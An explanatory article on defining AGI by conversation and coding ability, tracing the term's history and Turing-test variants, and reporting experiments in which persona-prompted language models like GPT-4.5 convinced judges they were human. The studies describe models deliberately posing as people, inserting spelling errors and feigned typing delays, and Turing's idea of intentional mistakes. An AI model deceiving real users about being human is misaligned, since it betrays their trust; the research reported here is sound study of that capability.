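# Defining artificial general intelligence by human-like conversation and competent coding, and whether current AI systems qualify

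## What does it mean to define AGI by conversation and coding?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability comparable to a human's. Researchers and companies disagree about which abilities that has to include, and how much of each. One definition, called here the conversation-and-coding definition, counts a system as an AGI if it can pass as a person in ordinary conversation and write code as well as an entry-level programmer. This definition has no known founding text and circulates as a set of informal criteria. Its versions differ on how long the conversation should last, how hard the questioner should try to expose the machine, and what software the system should have to build.

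Defining AGI by conversation and coding is appealing because people can check whether a system meets the definition. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Fortune (2026) had called the term "stubbornly amorphous" six months earlier. The journalist George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties.

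This definition requires a single system to meet both conditions, so one program that chats and another that codes do not together qualify as an AGI. The AGI Society drew a similar distinction between systems when it assessed Astra. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only formalized and verified it, so the proof could not simply count as Astra's achievement.

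### The FizzBuzz exchange

A 2014 argument on the forum LessWrong, under a post titled *Will AGI surprise the world?*, shows how much the two conditions can matter. One commenter, who was privately working on an AGI design, thought AGI was one or two decades away, or two to five years with good funding. A sceptic replied that it was completely unrealistic to expect a machine to code as well as a human programmer within two to five years, and that 20 years looked like the bare minimum.

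The designer called this a straw man and said that machine-learning systems already "write" classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, better than any person could by hand. The sceptic answered that by that reasoning a pocket calculator is better at mathematics than Newton, since it computes cosines faster. The sceptic then asked whether the design could produce a correct FizzBuzz program from a description in English.

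FizzBuzz is a small exercise that interviewers use to screen out applicants who cannot program at all. The task is to print the numbers from 1 to 100, but to print "Fizz" in place of any multiple of 3, "Buzz" in place of any multiple of 5, and "FizzBuzz" in place of any multiple of both. In the programming language Python a solution looks like this:

```python
for n in range(1, 101):
    if n % 15 == 0:
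        print("FizzBuzz")
    elif n % 3 == 0:
        print("Fizz")
    elif n % 5 == 0:
        print("Buzz")
    else:
        print(n)
```

The expression `n % 15` gives the remainder when n is divided by 15, so a remainder of 0 means that n is divisible by both 3 and 5. The order of the checks matters because if a beginner tests for multiples of 3 first, the program runs without errors but wrongly prints "Fizz" at 15.

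The challenge is small, but it covers both halves of the definition, since the machine has to understand a request in ordinary English and then write code that works. The designer objected to the language half, arguing that an AGI would be a kind of alien and might come to understand human language only late in its development. FizzBuzz looks like a basic task of intelligence to people, the designer said, because people are good at dealing with other people. The designer then went further, arguing that an AGI need not be good at any particular thing, as long as it can *become* good at it given suitable inputs and enough computing power. The sceptic conceded that an early AGI might not understand human language, but held that it would, by definition, have to be good at the sort of cognitive tasks that humans are good at.

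Language models can now write FizzBuzz on request. This meets the challenge but doesn't settle the disagreement over what a machine must be able to do to count as AGI.

### Necessary, sufficient, or only evidence

"An AGI is a system that converses like a person and codes like a junior programmer" can be read as three different claims, which need different arguments.

A condition is *necessary* if nothing can be an AGI without meeting it. The 2014 designer denied that language was necessary, using an imagined alien as the counterexample. Coding has a plainer counterexample, since most adults cannot program and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A defender of the definition can fairly reply that those adults could learn to program if they had to. But this reply concedes much of the designer's point, because it makes the ability to learn the criterion and the coding test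 only a proxy for it.

A condition is *sufficient* for AGI if anything that meets it is an AGI. A counterexample here would be a system that passes both tests and still lacks general ability. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes something similar: a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best specialised programs. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. By the post's standard, it would not have general intelligence, because it would not necessarily be able to solve fairly arbitrary problems in fairly arbitrary settings, or transfer what it learned in one domain to another. It might still pass both tests if its parts included a good chat program and a good code writer.

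The weakest claim is that passing is *evidence* of general intelligence but does not guarantee it. Test makers often claim no more than this. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals without instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7% on it under the standard setup and 99.9% under a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. The AGI Society reported that the benchmark's makers caution against treating even a perfect result as proof of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) credits the computer scientist Alan Turing, who proposed the conversation test in 1950, with the similarly moderate view that the test can *indicate* general ability.

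One reason a pass is not proof of general intelligence is that a machine that does well on an exam written for people may not be able to do what a person with the same score could do. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made this point in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this to a shared factor, known as *g*, though others dispute that explanation. Because of this pattern, a person's score on a short test is evidence about abilities the test doesn't cover. We can't assume the same pattern holds for a machine, whose training data may have included the answers.

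The claim that passing the two tests is necessary for AGI is the hardest of the three to defend, and most people who favour the tests do not need it. The open question is whether passing them is sufficient for AGI or only good evidence of it.

### Why conversation and code go together

This definition attracts interest now because of language models. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word of a passage. It writes by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. Computer code is also text, so the same model can hold a conversation and write a program. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a task in many steps. To fix a bug, for example, it can open the relevant files, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again.

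Conversation is part of the definition because it can turn to any subject. A questioner may ask about a childhood, a football match, a pun or a sum, and a machine prepared for only some of these will eventually be asked about something else. Researchers informally call such problems "AI-complete", meaning that solving them would take general intelligence because no special-purpose method would be enough. Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* illustrates the idea with translation, a seemingly narrow task. A good translator must read and write two languages, follow the author's argument, know the subject and reproduce what the author meant.

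Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further and calls language an "AGI-complete" task. He argues that to predict the next word well, a model has to learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar, and that the range of things people can ask it to do becomes open-ended. Musser points out that language and reasoning are separable in humans, since brain damage can take away a person's ability to speak or understand words but leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate the two so cleanly. If he is right, fluent conversation is stronger evidence of other abilities in a language model than in a person. But his claim is about how these models work internally, which conversation alone cannot confirm.

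Coding has an exact standard of correctness, which conversation lacks. A vague or evasive answer often passes in small talk, and may even charm a human questioner. The FizzBuzz program with its checks in the wrong order gives the wrong output at 15, whatever anyone thinks of its style. Writing a correct program requires turning a loose request into precise steps and keeping track of how they interact, including in cases the request didn't cover. Anyone can then run the program and compare the result with what was requested. This check doesn't depend on whether a judge likes the machine, though it can miss errors in cases nobody tries.

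Another reason to single out code is that AI systems are software, so a machine that can program might help build its successor. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, the 1997 paper that contains the first known use of the term AGI, considered the likelihood that AI systems with human-level knowledge and reasoning would work as engineers on their own improvement and then outdo human engineers at it. Companies have since adopted the idea as a strategy. According to the essay *agi (disambiguation)*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, aims to win the race to advanced AI by automating AI research first, which is why Claude is so good at coding. But an entry-level programmer is a long way from an AI researcher. The self-improvement argument explains why people watch coding ability so closely, but it does not show that coding at a junior level is a mark of general intelligence.

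Each test covers some of what the other misses, because a system that only writes code might be a narrow tool, and one that only chats might seem capable only because it is pleasant to talk to. The two tests together still leave out much that other definitions include, such as learning on the job and doing most kinds of paid work.

### Where the term and its tests come from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote that 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper was about war and arms races, and its definition of AGI reflects that. Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could gain general knowledge, reason with it, and do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. They had to be able to replace people in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning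 a battle. The definition does not require them to be conscious, to be built like a brain or to pass as human in conversation.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term, and it was later coined again. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would cause trouble. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), Goertzel recalled that he emailed friends for suggestions and that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. In the MIRI interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he said that he had felt the term lacked pizazz and that Gubrud had used it "in passing".

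Mitchell told Scientific American that the term AGI caught on among computer scientists who thought their colleagues had become too absorbed in single-task systems, such as the chess program Deep Blue, and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, set AGI work apart by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. The term named an ambition, but nobody had specified what would count as achieving it. Goertzel himself thought the word "general" was problematic, since every real system has limits and handles some kinds of problem better than others. Definitions have multiplied since, and *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many of them.

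One way to decide whether AGI has been reached is to use an operational definition, which states a test that a system either passes or fails. The 2013 MIRI post listed four such definitions of AGI, in what seemed to be increasing order of difficulty.

The list begins with a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and must tell which is which. The post used the version behind the $100,000 Loebner Prize, whose exact rules were still open. Roughly, a program would win by convincing half the judges that it was human during 30 minutes of free conversation, while also interpreting sound and images. The coffee test requires a robot to go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee, including finding the machine and the coffee and figuring out the buttons. The robot college student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as people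 do and earn a degree. The last and most demanding is the employment test of Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, which requires programs that can do the jobs people ordinarily do, or at least the economically important ones.

The list has no separate test for coding. The closest is the employment test, because programming is a job. The conversation-and-coding definition can therefore be seen as a compromise between the easiest and hardest tests on the list. It keeps the easiest test whole and reduces the hardest to the entry-level skills of a single occupation. This makes it much easier to apply than Nilsson's test, but also less reliable if machines turn out to be unusually good at programming.

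Chess once seemed to be a similar test of intelligence. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machines far more intelligent than humans within reach. Programs then overtook the best human players, but in 2013 MIRI still judged AGI to be several decades away. Newell and his colleagues had allowed for this outcome, though they saw no sign of it at the time. They wrote that there might be some trick to chess that was as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. It could be very effective and perhaps very simple, but it wouldn't help explain how people think. Anyone who treats conversation and coding as sufficient for AGI has to argue that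 no such trick exists for the two together.

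## What counts as passing as human in conversation?

Alan Turing left open most of the details that determine whether a machine passes as a person, and people who have since run or proposed Turing tests have settled them in very different ways.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question of whether machines can think but replaced it with a game. He wrote that using the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would turn the question into an opinion poll, which he considered absurd.

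In the first version of the game, the players are three people: a man, a woman and a judge, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The judge questions them and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. They type their answers so that their voices don't give them away. The man tries to mislead the judge. If asked about his hair, for example, he can describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the judge, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help, because the man can say the same.

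A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. His criterion compares two error rates and has no fixed percentage. If judges choose wrongly in 30 of 100 games when a man plays the deceiver, a machine does as well as the man if judges also choose wrongly in about 30 of 100 games against it. If the men had fooled the judges 45 times, the machine would need about 45.

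Turing's paper is less clear about what the machine has to imitate. If the woman stays in the game, the machine has to pass as a woman, as the man did. But later in the paper Turing restates the game with a man in the woman's role, so the judge only has to tell a machine from a person. In a 2004 edition of the paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland describes the now-standard form, with a computer, a human judge and one human witness (a witness is any person or machine the judge questions). This version is simpler, but it drops the man–woman games, whose error rate was the basis for comparison, so anyone who runs it has to set a pass mark another way.

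In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the witness pauses for about 30 seconds before answering 105,621, which is 100 too low. A computer could give the right answer at once, but that would expose it, and Turing remarked later in the paper that a well-programmed machine would make deliberate mistakes. He also saw that this made the game unfair. A man who pretended to be a computer would fail at once because of his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in its own way and still fail to pass as a man. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play the game well. On this view, passing is evidence that a machine can think, but failing is only weak evidence that it can't.

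Turing's best-known numbers come from a different part of the paper, where he gave his personal beliefs about the future. He expected that by about 2000, a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He presented this as conjecture. He did not say that a machine would pass by reaching that level, at which a judge could still do much better than guessing at random.

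### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

The American businessman Hugh Loebner turned the test into an annual contest, first held in 1991. According to the International Herald Tribune (2001), a program could win a silver medal and $25,000 by fooling half the judges in typed conversation. To win the gold medal and $100,000, it also had to look and sound like a human. Nobody expected a program to win either medal soon, so $2,000 went each year to the program the judges found most human.

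The organisers of the first contest made the game much easier by limiting each conversation to one topic and telling judges to talk as they would to another person, without trickery. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who refereed the contest, wrote in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the organisers wanted to give the computers "a fighting chance". He found both rules problematic. The rules took away the judge's freedom to change the subject, which Turing had counted among the advantages of his game.

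Later contests changed the format but kept the conversations short. At the third, held in San Diego, the judges were eight people from the media, among them the editor of Education Week (1993). Each judge held two conversations at every terminal, one of ten minutes and one of eight, on a set topic. In 2008 and 2009, judges had five minutes to talk to a program and a person at the same time, or about two and a half minutes for each. From 2010, they had 25 minutes for the pair.

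Evasion helps a program in a short conversation. IOL reported that, in a contest at a British university, a program called Elbot told a judge it had mistakenly poured milk instead of oil over its breakfast, which had then rusted. The joke was meant to help Elbot dominate the conversation so that the judge would not steer it towards subjects the program couldn't handle. Elbot did not win the silver medal, which no program had won by then.

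Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that three programmers began developing in Saint Petersburg in 2001, lowered expectations by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges tended to forgive its bad grammar and ignorance. *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the results of two contests. In 2012, 30 judges questioned 25 people and five programs, and the best program, Goostman, fooled them 29% of the time. In June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, it fooled 10 of 30 judges, or 33%. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, considered this a pass because it exceeded 30%.

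The 30% figure comes from Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, which means the machine would fool them at least 30% of the time. Over the years, people came to treat that number as his threshold. To apply his actual criterion, the organisers would have had to find out how often a person playing the deceiver fools the same judges. Goostman would also have fallen below 30% if two of the ten judges it fooled had decided differently.

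Goostman, a chatbot that could do little except chat, met the announced pass mark in 2014. This is a problem for the conversation-and-coding definition because "ordinary conversation" sounds like a relaxed, fairly short chat, which is roughly what the judges had. To be useful, the conversation half of the definition needs longer conversations or a higher pass mark, preferably both.

### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

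The most detailed rules come from a 2002 bet in which the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that one would. Kapor thought a machine would lack the understanding of subtle human experiences and emotions needed to impersonate a person. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, hosts the wager. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

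*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) contains the rules for the test. A committee of three runs it, with one member for each side and a third with a middle position. For each trial, the committee picks three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges do not know personally or by reputation. The fourth witness is the computer. Each judge interviews each witness for two hours by instant messaging, which comes to eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A full session has at least three trials, or at least 72 hours of interviews.

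All four witnesses try to make their responses as human as possible, and all may invent a life history. The 2002 rules do not allow the human witnesses to get help from a computer, which would now include consulting a chatbot.

After the interviews, each judge labels each of the four witnesses "human" or "machine" and ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The committee then takes each witness's median rank, the middle of its three ranks. To pass, the computer must get a verdict of "human" from at least two of the three judges, and its median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two of the three human witnesses.

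Here is an invented set of votes:

| Witness | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2, human | 3, human | 1, machine | 2 |
| Person A | 4, human | 4, human | 3, human | 4 |
| Person B | 3, human | 1, machine | 4, human | 3 |
| Person C | 1, machine | 2, human | 2, human | 2 |

The computer meets the first condition, because judges 1 and 2 took it for a person. It does not meet the second, because its median of 2 equals person C's but is lower than A's and B's, so Kapor wins this trial. If judge 1 had found the computer slightly more convincing than person B and swapped their ranks, the computer's ranks would have been 3, 3 and 1, with a median of 3, and B's would have been 2, 1 and 4, with a median of 2. The computer would then have passed, because its median would have been higher than both B's and C's.

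With so few judges, luck matters a lot. Suppose a machine imitates people so well that each judge can only guess at random which of the four witnesses it is. Each judge then has a 3/4 chance of picking a person instead. The chance that at least two of the three judges do so is (3/4)³ + 3 × (3/4)² × (1/4), or about 84%, so even this machine would fail the first condition in about one trial in six. Holding several trials would help, but the published rules define a pass for a single trial and do not explain how to combine the results of three, so the committee would have to decide.

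Nobody has won the bet yet. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether Goostman's result settled it, Kapor answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and Kurzweil did not claim victory either. More recently, two language models passed a Turing test, according to *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026), but such results do not automatically settle the bet. Under the interpretation in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation can decide it. In September 2026 Kurzweil still stood by his forecast for around 2029, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

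Forecasters disagree about who will win. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of Metaculus, a site that pools probability estimates, whether a computer would pass the bet's test in time. In autumn 2025 the pooled estimate was 85%, from 525 forecasters. Traders on the prediction market Manifold put the probability at 60% in July 2025. In June 2026, the 985 traders in a larger Manifold market on the same test put it at 54%.

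One possible reason the figure was lower, despite progress in AI over those months, appears in the traders' comments under Manifold's *AGI When?*. One trader argued that companies train their models to be honest and nobody will train a model to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, so Kurzweil could lose under a strict reading of the rules. The same trader thought that one side might concede without a test. These are only comments, but they suggest that the price reflects more than traders' views of what AI can do.

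### Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster, wrote a stricter set of conditions for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means that the machine communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that all the judges are experts on current AI and the ways in which it fails, and so are the human witnesses. In an "adversarial" test the judges do their best to unmask the machine, while the human witnesses do their best to prove that they are human. Everyone except the machine is trying to make it lose. (Other Metaculus questions add further tasks to a test of this kind.)

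These conditions close the loopholes that helped Goostman and Elbot. An expert judge can ask for things that current models are known to get wrong, and two hours leave time to return to subjects the machine has avoided. The witnesses' instructions matter just as much. A bored person who gives careless answers for five minutes can make a machine look human by comparison, while an expert who is trying to prove that they are human can give the judge much better evidence.

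Barnett's pass mark, however, is lenient. At least half of the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses, which means at least one witness if there are five. If judges couldn't tell the machine from the people, only about one in six would rank it as the least human of the six participants. Barnett's rule allows half of the judges to rank it last, so a machine could be noticeably less convincing than the people and still pass.

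In autumn 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, from 175 forecasters, was that a machine would first pass this test on 10 May 2029. The middle half of the forecast ran from 9 November 2026, which has now passed, to October 2033.

The versions differ on almost everything except that the judge and the witnesses communicate in ordinary language:

| Test | Duration | Judges' expertise | Human witnesses' instructions | Medium | Pass mark |
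|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's game | Open; five minutes in his forecast | Open; "average" in his forecast | Help the judge | Typed text | Judge errs as often as in the man–woman game |
| Loebner Prize, silver medal | Mostly 5 to 25 minutes in the annual contests | Varied; media people at the third contest | Converse naturally | Typed text | Fool half the judges |
| Goostman contest, 2014 | Five minutes | Not limited to experts | Be themselves | Typed text | Fool more than 30% of judges |
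| Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Two hours per judge and witness | Left to the committee | Respond in as human a way as possible | Instant messaging | Fool two of three judges and match the median rank of two of three people |
| Barnett's test | At least two hours | Experts on current AI | Prove that they are human | Any that allows natural language | Half the judges rate it above at least 20% of the people |

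### How often must the machine win?

Modern experiments usually follow the standard version of the game, in which a judge compares one machine with one person and decides which is human. The machine's win rate is the share of rounds in which the judge picks the machine as the human. If judges can't tell the two apart, it will be about 50%. People have used three rules to decide whether a machine has passed.

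Under the rule behind the Goostman announcement, a machine passes if it fools the judges at least 30% of the time. This is a low bar, because a machine can meet it even when judges correctly tell it from a person 70% of the time.

A stricter rule requires a win rate of at least 50%. That is the right target, but the rule doesn't allow for chance. A machine indistinguishable from a person would still win fewer than 50 rounds in about 46% of 100-round studies, just as a fair coin often lands heads fewer than 50 times in 100 tosses.

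To allow for luck, researchers can instead count the machine as passing if its win rate does not differ significantly from 50%, the average result of pure guessing. A difference usually counts as significant if guessing would produce one at least that large in fewer than 5% of studies.

The trouble is that a small study can hardly detect a difference at all. Suppose that a machine wins 50 of 100 rounds. The usual formula for a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true win rate in 95% of such studies, gives

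$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.5 \pm 0.098$$

The interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so judges could still catch a machine with a perfect score of 50 out of 100 in six rounds out of ten in the long run. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many rounds, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds.

The fewer rounds a study has, the worse a machine can do and still pass under this rule. The following figures come from an exact two-sided test at the 5% level:

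| Rounds | Fewest wins that pass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 469 | 47% |

The second row matches Goostman's score in 2014. If each of the 30 judges' decisions counts as one round against one person, Goostman's 10 wins do not differ significantly from chance, so the chatbot passes under a rule that sounds much more scientific than a 30% threshold. With the same win rate over 300 rounds, it would have failed by a wide margin. The rule treats a lack of evidence that judges can spot the machine as evidence that they can't. In a study of 100 rounds, a machine with a true win rate of 40% would pass slightly more than half the time.

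A better approach is to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. If 45% is close enough to 50%, the whole 95% interval should lie above 45%. A machine that wins exactly half its rounds needs about 385 rounds to meet this condition, and one that wins slightly less than half needs more. This count holds only if the rounds are independent. Ten rounds in which the same judge falls for the same trick carry less information than ten rounds with different judges.

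Results well above 50% are hard to interpret. As one trader pointed out in the comments under Manifold's *AGI When?*, judges who pick the machine as the human more than half the time would do better to choose at random. If a machine wins 70% of its rounds, something distinguishes it from the people, but the judges are misinterpreting it, perhaps by taking the machine's friendliness as a mark of humanity. Judges who learned this could reverse their choices and be right 70% of the time. Such a machine has clearly fooled its judges, but it might not fool them again after they had time to learn.

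The 50% mark also loses its meaning when judges see only one witness at a time and answer "human" or "machine". Suspicious judges may call many real people machines. If they accept real people as human in 70% of conversations and the machine in 50%, the machine is doing clearly worse than a person. A fair test compares the machine's rate with the rate for real people, the kind of baseline Turing built into his criterion. This comparison requires more data because both rates are uncertain. With 100 conversations of each kind, the 20-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 13 points either way.

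## Have language models passed the Turing test?

Several language models have passed the standard Turing test, in which a judge compares one machine with one person. They did so with a persona prompt, which told them to play a particular human character. The best evidence comes from a series of tests that cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran at the University of California San Diego.

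### Judging one witness at a time

In the first large tests of language models, each judge talked to a single witness. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) described the biggest, an online game from AI21 Labs that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month. Players chatted for two minutes with either another player or a bot, then guessed which it was. They had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, so each side usually sent only four or five messages.

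The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2, and each had a persona. One was a witty production worker from Rio de Janeiro who made spelling mistakes and never used capital letters. The developers delayed the bots' replies to imitate typing, gave them local news and weather, and programmed some to end the chat if a player wrote something offensive.

Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They recognised 73% of human partners as human and 60% of bots as bots, so they mistook bots for people 40% of the time. That is more than the 30% that the organisers of Eugene Goostman's 2014 test required, but far below the 73% rate at which players judged real people to be human.

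Many players guessed wrong because of their assumptions about machines. They associated rudeness with people, for example, and identified bots that used vulgar language only 52% of the time. When a bot's message made no sense, players often concluded that a person was pretending to be a bot. Some people did pretend, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages. However, 75% of the people paired with these pretenders still recognised them as human.

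Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, objected that two minutes left no time for difficult questions and that players spent part of it trying to prove they were human. In Jones and Bergen's own public test, one participant judged the other, the witness, in a conversation of up to five minutes. GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, while real people did so in 66%. For comparison, the test included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords and fills in ready-made replies. ELIZA passed in 22% of games, slightly more often than GPT-3.5 did with any prompt.

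That test recruited volunteers through social media and let them play as often as they liked. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a more controlled version, in which 500 paid participants played one round each. Judges thought GPT-4 was human in 54% of its rounds, compared with 50% for GPT-3.5, 22% for ELIZA and 67% for real people.

Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4's result as a pass because the rate at which judges took it for human did not differ significantly from 50%. But the judges accepted real people significantly more often. The study therefore shows that people easily mistake GPT-4 for a person in a short chat, but not that it seems as human as a real person.

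### The three-party experiments

Adding a second witness makes the test harder for the machine. The judge can compare the machine's answers directly with a real person's and knows that exactly one of the two is human, so a suspicious judge can't call both witnesses machines. In earlier three-party tests of older language models, judges correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

Jones and Bergen ran two five-minute experiments of this kind and released the results in March 2025 as a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The full paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), appeared in the journal PNAS in May 2026 and added a 15-minute experiment. They preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, which prevents researchers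 from trying many analyses and presenting the most flattering one as planned.

The first experiment had 126 participants, psychology undergraduates at UCSD with an average age of 21, who received course credit. The second repeated it with 158 people, with an average age of 39, from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a human witness. The judges saw both conversations side by side in what looked like an ordinary messaging app and could ask anything. They then chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The median round lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages.

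The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and Llama each played both with and without a persona prompt. The table gives each machine's win rate, with the number of rounds in brackets:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (107) | 76% (147) | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% (108) | 65% (139) | 56% |
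| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% (53) | 47% (70) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (65) | 42% (76) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% (60) | 27% (73) | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (54) | 25% (71) | 21% |

Jones and Bergen's main criterion for a pass was a win rate not significantly below 50%, but judges who clicked at random would also produce that rate. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to guard against this. Judges correctly identified the human paired with ELIZA about three times in four, so they were clearly paying some attention, and the experiment was large enough to detect a weak machine.

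The choice of rule does not change the result for GPT-4.5 with a persona, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. The 95% intervals were roughly 60% to 78% for the undergraduates and 69% to 82% on Prolific. Each judge talked to it only once, so a few gullible judges could not have produced the result.

Llama's pass is less secure. Judges on Prolific also chose it as the human more often than they chose the real people, but undergraduate judges chose it in 49 of 108 rounds, with an interval from about 36% to 55%. That range is consistent with Llama being as convincing as a person, but also with judges identifying it as the machine nearly two times in three. Llama passes under Jones and Bergen's criterion but not under a stricter rule that requires the whole interval to lie above 45%.

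The undergraduates did better than the Prolific judges against every machine, possibly because they had more in common with the human witnesses, who were fellow students, and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over another student more than two-thirds of the time.

### What the persona prompt did

GPT-4.5's win rate was 73% with the persona and 36% without it. Both prompts instructed the model to convince the judge in a Turing test that it was human, and both included the instructions given to the human players, a description of the screen and news from after the model's training. The persona prompt also instructed it to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

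Jones and Bergen had picked this character after trying five prompts and seven language models in an exploratory study. They tested it again on new participants, so the final result didn't include the games they had used to choose the best prompt. Including those games could have exaggerated its success.

Their 2023 experiment had already shown how much the wording of the prompt matters. GPT-4 passed as human in 31% of 446 games with one prompt and in 50% of 855 games with another. The better prompt described someone young and sassy who typed mostly in lower case, was bad at maths and wasn't really trying to convince anyone. Spelling mistakes seemed to help too. When the researchers changed that prompt to ask for only a few errors, the success rate fell to 35%, although that figure comes from only 57 games.

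One objection is that the people who wrote the prompt deserve some of the credit for the pass. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a model with no prompt would fail trivially by admitting that it is an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, removing the need for a prompt. These replies establish that the prompted system passed, but they don't explain why a model that knew it was in a Turing test failed to come up with a suitable character for itself. Bergen acknowledged this in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego press release about the study, saying that the models can appear human but have "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take".

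The human witnesses had no such coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Nobody has reported trying this, so we don't know how much of GPT-4.5's lead over real people came from its skill at conversation and how much from a well-chosen character.

Personas also mislead AI judges. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, took 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute experiments and asked newer models to decide which of each pair was between two people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 76%, compared with 55% for the original human judges. The persona made a large difference to all of them:

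| Judge | Correct, machine without persona | Correct, machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Original human judges | 69% | 40% |

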